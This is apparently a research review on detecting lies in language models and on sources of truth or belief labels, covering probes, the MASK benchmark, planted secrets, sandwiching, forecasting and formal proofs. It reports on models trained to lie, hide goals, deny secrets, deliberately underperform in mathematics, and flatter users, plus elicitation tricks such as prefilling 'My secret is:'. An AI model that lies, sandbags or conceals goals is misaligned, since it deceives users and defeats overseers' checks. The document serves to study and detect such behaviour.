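Part of the drop comes from the thresholds, which the researchers set so that each detector in the table flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. The top probe's AUROC on the trained liars was 0.75, so it still ranked lies above honest replies more often than not, even though its balanced accuracy was barely above guessing. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives a similar example from Liars' Bench, where a probe had an average AUROC of 0.878 over five datasets but a balanced accuracy of 0.630 at the benchmark's threshold. Detectors with thresholds set on the same ordinary chat data can all miss the same unusual lies because the thresholds are too high, and better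 labels for factual claims would not fix that shared failure.

### More training data for probes

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported much better results for probes. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, which they believe is the largest and most varied set of its kind. In nearly all of them, the conversation itself determines whether the last reply is false. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer and then say "Yes" when the user asks if it answered accurately. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on these transcripts, including some that combine activations from many layers and many points in the text.

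On the 90 questions about censored topics, every kind of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of the six models tested. However, the test included only replies that a judge rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true, which made it easier. Casademunt and colleagues had also removed contradictory cases, but by a looser standard.

The probes also did well on most models with hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight models, seven that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie and one that they added themselves. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models and just above 0.8 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender. The probes did poorly only on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, where AUROC was 0.63.

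Asking the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" worked about as well as a probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The two methods may draw on the same information inside the model, in which case running both would add little. Alternatively, each may catch lies the other misses. The medians are consistent with both explanations, but counting the lies that both methods miss would show which is right.

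Hollinsworth and colleagues' success is hard to reconcile with Hopkins and colleagues' finding that more variety in training did not help. But the methods differ in several ways, and the lies differ too. One group trained probes on 28 sources, while the other fine-tuned language models on a handful of types. A cautious conclusion is that poor transfer is not inevitable, and that a failure in one study does not establish a fixed limit of the method.

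### Labels, model or test?

If probes, fine-tuning and prompting miss the same falsehoods, the cause could be their labels, the model they all depend on, or the tests developers used to choose them, and each cause would need a different fix.

Probes can inherit a shared weakness from their training data. For example, nearly all the older probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had partly learned to detect obedience. Honesty fine-tuning may not have this weakness. Wang and colleagues trained models to confess despite instructions to deceive, so the honest responses in their data are the disobedient ones. Two methods that both use labels people can check can therefore have different or even opposite biases.

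The evidence that labels cause failures across all three kinds of method is weaker. Prompting did worst on Anthropic's hidden-goal model, even though it involves no training on labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues greatly improved detection of hidden goals with labels that anyone can check by reading the transcript, so that improvement didn't require labels that are harder to check. But none of these tests includes questions on which informed people are wrong, so they can't rule out that all three methods track expert opinion.

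Probes, honesty training and prompting all depend on the same base model, and none can bring out a belief the model doesn't have. Hopkins and colleagues describe a case in which a model picks an answer because it is marked with a star, then explains the choice by the content of the question. The part of the model that writes the explanation may have no information about the star. If so, neither asking the model nor fine-tuning it to answer would help, and a probe would have to find the information elsewhere in the model.

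Hollinsworth and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to recommend a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When the model denied this goal to a business customer, the probe detected the lie almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model denied it to a user on the free tier, the AUROC was 0.75, and at a strict threshold the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal when it is talking to free users. If so, an honest model would give the same denial, and honesty fine-tuning and prompting would probably miss the goal too.

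Using a different model as a judge might help, but models can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one collection of tests. More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, including some with no known connection. This counts against treating a second model's agreement as independent evidence, though it doesn't show how often two models go wrong on the same questions, which matters more for joint failure.

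Studies of lie detection often reuse each other's material. For example, Wang and colleagues and Hopkins and colleagues both drew on the MASK benchmark, and Wang and colleagues modelled one of their settings on Liars' Bench. If those sources lack some kind of lie, many studies will lack it too, and several methods will seem to work because none of them was tested on it.

Labelling errors can do the opposite and make detectors seem to miss the same lies more often than they do. Suppose a test contains 1,000 replies labelled as lies, but 50 are honest mistakes. Three detectors correctly classify all 50 as honest, and each independently misses 20% of the 950 real lies. All three will then appear to miss the same 58 or so lies (50 + 950 × 0.008). That is 5.8% of the supposed lies, about seven times the true rate of 0.8%. Hopkins and colleagues' experience with their labels suggests that errors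 on this scale are realistic.

A more basic limitation is that researchers can count a reply as a lie only if they have evidence that the model believes otherwise, such as a truthful answer to a neutral question or an admission in its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that gathering this evidence is itself a form of lie detection, so a test leaves out any lie that no method can expose in any setting. If such lies made up the 10% blind spot in the example, researchers who counted every shared miss would still report 0.14%.

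## What could replace human-checked truth labels?

When people can't check a claim, its label has to come from something other than their own judgment. One option is to label whether the model believes the claim instead of whether it is true.

### Asking with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues label a model's beliefs for the MASK benchmark by asking it the same neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions for yes/no facts. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise, they treat the neutral answer as its belief and count the model as lying if it gives a different answer under pressure, for instance in a press statement.

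Here are the possible results for one of their facts, the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The wrong figure is invented.

| Neutral answer (B) | Answer under pressure (S) | Is the belief accurate? | Belief label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Honest |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | Lie |
| 4% | 4% | No | Honest |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | Lie |

Truth labels would misclassify the last two rows, counting the sincere mistake as dishonest and the accidentally true lie as honest.

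Among ten well-known models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The honesty score is one minus this share, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. No model gave clearly honest answers in more than 46% of examples.

A second language model extracts the answers and makes some errors. Its results agreed with manual labels 86.4% of the time on a sample of 150 examples. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its admissions and denials matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

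All of MASK's questions concern verifiable facts, but comparing a model's statement (S) with its belief (B) doesn't require anyone to verify them. The same comparison could therefore cover claims that people can't check because the work is too great, they lack the expertise, or nobody observed the events. It is much less suitable for claims about a model's own goals, because a model that hides a goal has a reason to hide it whenever anyone asks, so there may be no neutral question that would elicit its belief.

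The comparison also depends on the neutral answer being honest. In both situations, a human simulator would report what people conclude, so MASK would always label it honest.

### When the prompt changes the belief

Even if the model's answer to a neutral prompt is honest, it may believe something else under a different prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then kept insisting it was Qwen unless they gave it strong contrary evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so obedience alone doesn't seem to explain the result. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, it would be wrong to label its claim a lie because it differed from its usual answer.

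MASK's prompts have the opposite problem, since models may not believe them. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of each prompt most likely had. For MASK prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. When told to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

This matters most for one of MASK's six categories, in which the prompt supplies the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that this category has no neutral questions. The label depends on the assumption that the model believes what the prompt tells it. The example of the secret service agent who reassures the President comes from this category.

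Even a correct label of what a model believes doesn't show why the model said something false. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden. The owner thinks the dog needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be like the dog. One test is to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour adapts, as a bluffer's would.

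Smith and colleagues think agents might give better evidence of what they believe than chatbots do, because agents take actions as well as answer questions. If a chatbot contradicts itself, nothing else it does shows which statement it believes. But if a coding agent calls a file harmless and then carefully avoids running it, its actions suggest that it believes otherwise.

### Reading the belief in the model's reasoning

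Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to hide something. For most families, they found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then looked for evidence of belief in the reasoning that some models write before they answer.

One of the researchers' own 13 models acts as though the user is female. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and uses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". But it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

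They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks that didn't ask about it. The models with a gender secret acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed a male user 23% of the time. The models that deliberately underperform in mathematics were more consistent, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

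These belief labels can be made without truth labels. The user in the bakery example doesn't exist, so there is no true answer about her gender, but there is good evidence of what the model takes it to be. The same study's test of prompted lies again uses truth labels in place of belief labels. It includes only trivia questions that the model answers correctly, according to an answer key, when asked neutrally.

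Smith and colleagues point out that labels based on a model's written reasoning would also mark deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down. A detector that recognised only written plans to deceive could then get a perfect score. This flaw may do little harm while models need to write out complicated plans, but more capable models may not need to.

### Planting a secret

Experimenters can create labels for a model's hidden knowledge by planting the knowledge themselves. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models this way. One follows encoded instructions, another acts on a belief about the user's gender, and the third gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training data.

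Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required that knowledge. For example, they asked the third model to pick a word and give hints about it, to see whether it would pick the secret one. The trained models did about as well on these tasks as ordinary models with the secret written in the prompt.

A smaller language model then had to guess each secret using various elicitation methods. Simple tricks worked best, such as starting the secret-keeping model's reply with "My secret is:" and letting it finish the sentence. With these, the guesser was right more than 90% of the time on the encoded instructions and on the user's gender, where chance is 50%. They worked less well on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, though asking for the word in another language helped. Methods that read the secret-keeping model's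 activations also beat the baseline in most cases, but by less.

Planting secrets in models gives reliable labels for claims about a model's own goals and instructions, which are the hardest claims to label. But a planted secret may be easier to find than a natural one. In an early version of the study, the researchers trained the secret-word models on little except conversations about the word. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. They warn that secrets acquired over long, complex training may be spread more widely through a model.

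Researchers also have to show that the model knows the secret and hasn't merely learned a habit. Cooney and colleagues think a habit is hard to rule out for the secret-word and encoded-instruction models. They consider the gender models the best-supported of the earlier open ones, but found that even these models' beliefs were less stable than the original tests suggested. Smith and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with training a model on invented documents to give it a false belief. The model doesn't always adopt the belief, particularly if it is implausible.

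### Withholding the experts' answers

Some people can check claims that others can't. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, proposed using this difference to test oversight methods, in a design called sandwiching. The model is better at answering the questions than the non-experts who supervise it, but worse than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from it without help from the experts, who only judge the results at the end.

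*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple version of this design. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Some questions came from MMLU. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than people without it.

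The experiment was small, with 100 questions and five participants for each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for doing too well without help (84% on MMLU, compared with 57% for the rest). The exclusions fit the design, which needs people who know less than the model, but they probably also made the assistant look more helpful. Bowman and colleagues also used existing answer keys instead of experts.

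Sandwiching uses the same labels as other methods but hides them from the supervisors. It can show whether a method works on claims that its users can't check, which is the situation developers expect to face. It can also expose a model that simulates non-experts, but not one that simulates the experts. Success on claims that the experts can check is only indirect evidence that a method will work on claims too hard for them to check.

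Experts may also disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Breaking a hard question into parts may still leave some like this one, which have no agreed answer to withhold.

Researchers still use the sandwiching design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who can't fully specify the software they want, and an expert evaluates the resulting document. Sandwiching is meant to test scalable oversight protocols, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

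#### Labels that only rule answers out

An expert who doesn't know the right answer may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such "complementary" labels on tasks that no single expert could label fully.

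In the simplest case, each question has K options and the experts rule out one of the wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy A picks a wrong option with probability 1 − A, and that option is the one the experts ruled out with probability 1/(K − 1). If r is the share of questions on which the model picks the ruled-out option, then

A = 1 − (K − 1)r.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and picks the option an expert ruled out 80 times. Its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. The standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the experts had supplied full answers. This method therefore needs between three and four times as many questions for the same precision. The estimate is wrong if experts mostly rule out options that the model would never pick. The labels still come from human knowledge, but no one person needs to have all of it.

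### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can provide a truth label for a claim that nobody could check when the model made it. A laboratory can ask a model to predict an experiment's result and then run the experiment. Researchers can label a forecast of next month's inflation in a few weeks, once the actual figure is known.

If the model gives probabilities, its developers can reward it with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is its forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A model that believes an event is 70% likely can expect these scores:

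| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The model's best policy is to report what it believes. A human simulator can also score worse than an honest model here, because the outcome doesn't depend on what people expected. This is an advantage over sandwiching, where the experts' opinion determines which answers count as correct.

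The main drawback of using outcomes as truth labels is that they can take a long time to arrive. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and detectors first registered one in 2015. The detection settled whether the waves exist, but we can't infer from it what Einstein believed in 1936, when he wrote a paper arguing that they didn't. Similarly, an outcome shows whether a model's claim is true, but we can use it as a label for what the model believes only if the model is well informed.

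Researchers can avoid the wait by using past events from after the model's training data ends, as long as no later information has leaked into the data. Either way, outcomes can label only claims for which evidence eventually appears. To rely on the model's other claims, developers must assume that it is equally honest about them. This assumption could fail if the model can predict which claims will be tested by later evidence, because it might be honest only about those.

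### Checking proofs by machine

Computers can check mathematical proofs, however long they are. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so the claim can be reliably labeled true without anyone having to understand the proof.

Suppose an AI company publishes many new mathematical results by one of its models, and only some come with Lean proofs. A machine can check those proofs, but the other results still need human reviewers.

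Researchers could use such a collection to test a truth probe by training the probe on school arithmetic and scoring it on the results that have Lean proofs. If those results are new, there would be no established opinion about them for the probe to track. The test would also need false claims, such as altered versions of the theorems that have been formally disproved. It would not show how well the probe works on the rest of the collection, because results that are easy to formalize may differ from those that aren't.

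The checker verifies only what the author wrote in the formal language, so someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original claim. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, 1 divided by 0 equals 0 by convention, so a formal statement that involves division may not mean what its author intended. But checking a short statement is usually far easier than checking a long proof.

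For claims about mathematics or about software with a precise specification, a proof can sometimes provide a truth label even when checking the claim would otherwise take too much work or need expertise nobody has. Proofs can't settle empirical questions, such as whether it rained somewhere last year, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false.

### Training a model on descriptions of its judge

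A different approach keeps the unreliable labels but tells the model how unreliable they are. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they use the trained model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope the model behaves as that evaluator would want. They connect this to eliciting latent knowledge, since the model may have a good idea of what an ideal evaluator would approve of.

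They report two small experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political texts with four different slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the slant in each prompt. They then asked the model for "unbiased" answers to new questions. It was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after training on the same texts without the slant named. The original model, before fine-tuning, scored 82.0%. Naming the slant therefore undid only part of the damage from the biased texts, which is still useful if developers can't avoid such data.

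In the second experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's one-digit sum was correct. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training.

| User's sum | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |

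Without a description of the evaluator, the rate of false agreement after training was 47.9%, about where it started. With descriptions, and with suggestibility set to 0% in the final test, the rate averaged 21.6%. The model learned to use the description in six of these nine training runs but stayed sycophantic in the other three.

The reward table explains much of this result. If every level of suggestibility is equally common, accepting a wrong sum earns 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model that isn't given s gains little from checking the sums. A model that is given s learns that checking increases its reward when s is low. At s = 0.5, rejecting a wrong sum already earns twice as much as accepting it. Going from 0.5 to 0 is a small extrapolation, because the model had already earned more for correct verdicts from the stricter evaluators in training.

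To calculate the rewards, Harris and colleagues also had to know which sums were correct. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so neither experiment tests the method on a claim that people can't check. Even if the method worked on such a claim, a model asked to satisfy a perfect judge might only imitate the wisest people it has read about.

### Coverage, cost and independence from human belief

| Source | Uncheckable claims it could cover | Main cost | Could it expose a model that simulates experts? |
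|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral and pressured answers | Those needing too much work or missing expertise, and unobserved events | A few extra questions per claim | No |
| Planted secrets | The model's own goals and instructions | Training a model for each secret and verifying its belief | Only about the planted secret |
| Withheld expert answers | Those beyond the supervisors but not the experts | Experts' time | No |
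| Later outcomes | Unobserved events and predictions that later produce evidence | Waiting | Yes |
| Formal proofs | Mathematical claims that need too much work or missing expertise | Writing the claim and proof formally | Yes |
| Descriptions of the evaluator | None tested so far | Describing each evaluator accurately | Untested |

Comparing a model's answers with and without pressure to lie is the easiest way to get labels and covers the most claims, but it assumes that the model is honest when nobody gives it a reason to lie. Outcomes and proofs don't need this assumption and can show that informed opinion is wrong, but they cover fewer claims and establish whether a claim is true rather than whether the model believes it.

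Combining the sources would still leave some important claims without an independent label. Suppose a model outputs the claim that a proposed way of training its successor won't give the successor harmful goals. No one can yet state this as a theorem, and experts may disagree about the evidence. The outcome might eventually show whether the claim is true, but only after developers have trained the successor and perhaps started using it.
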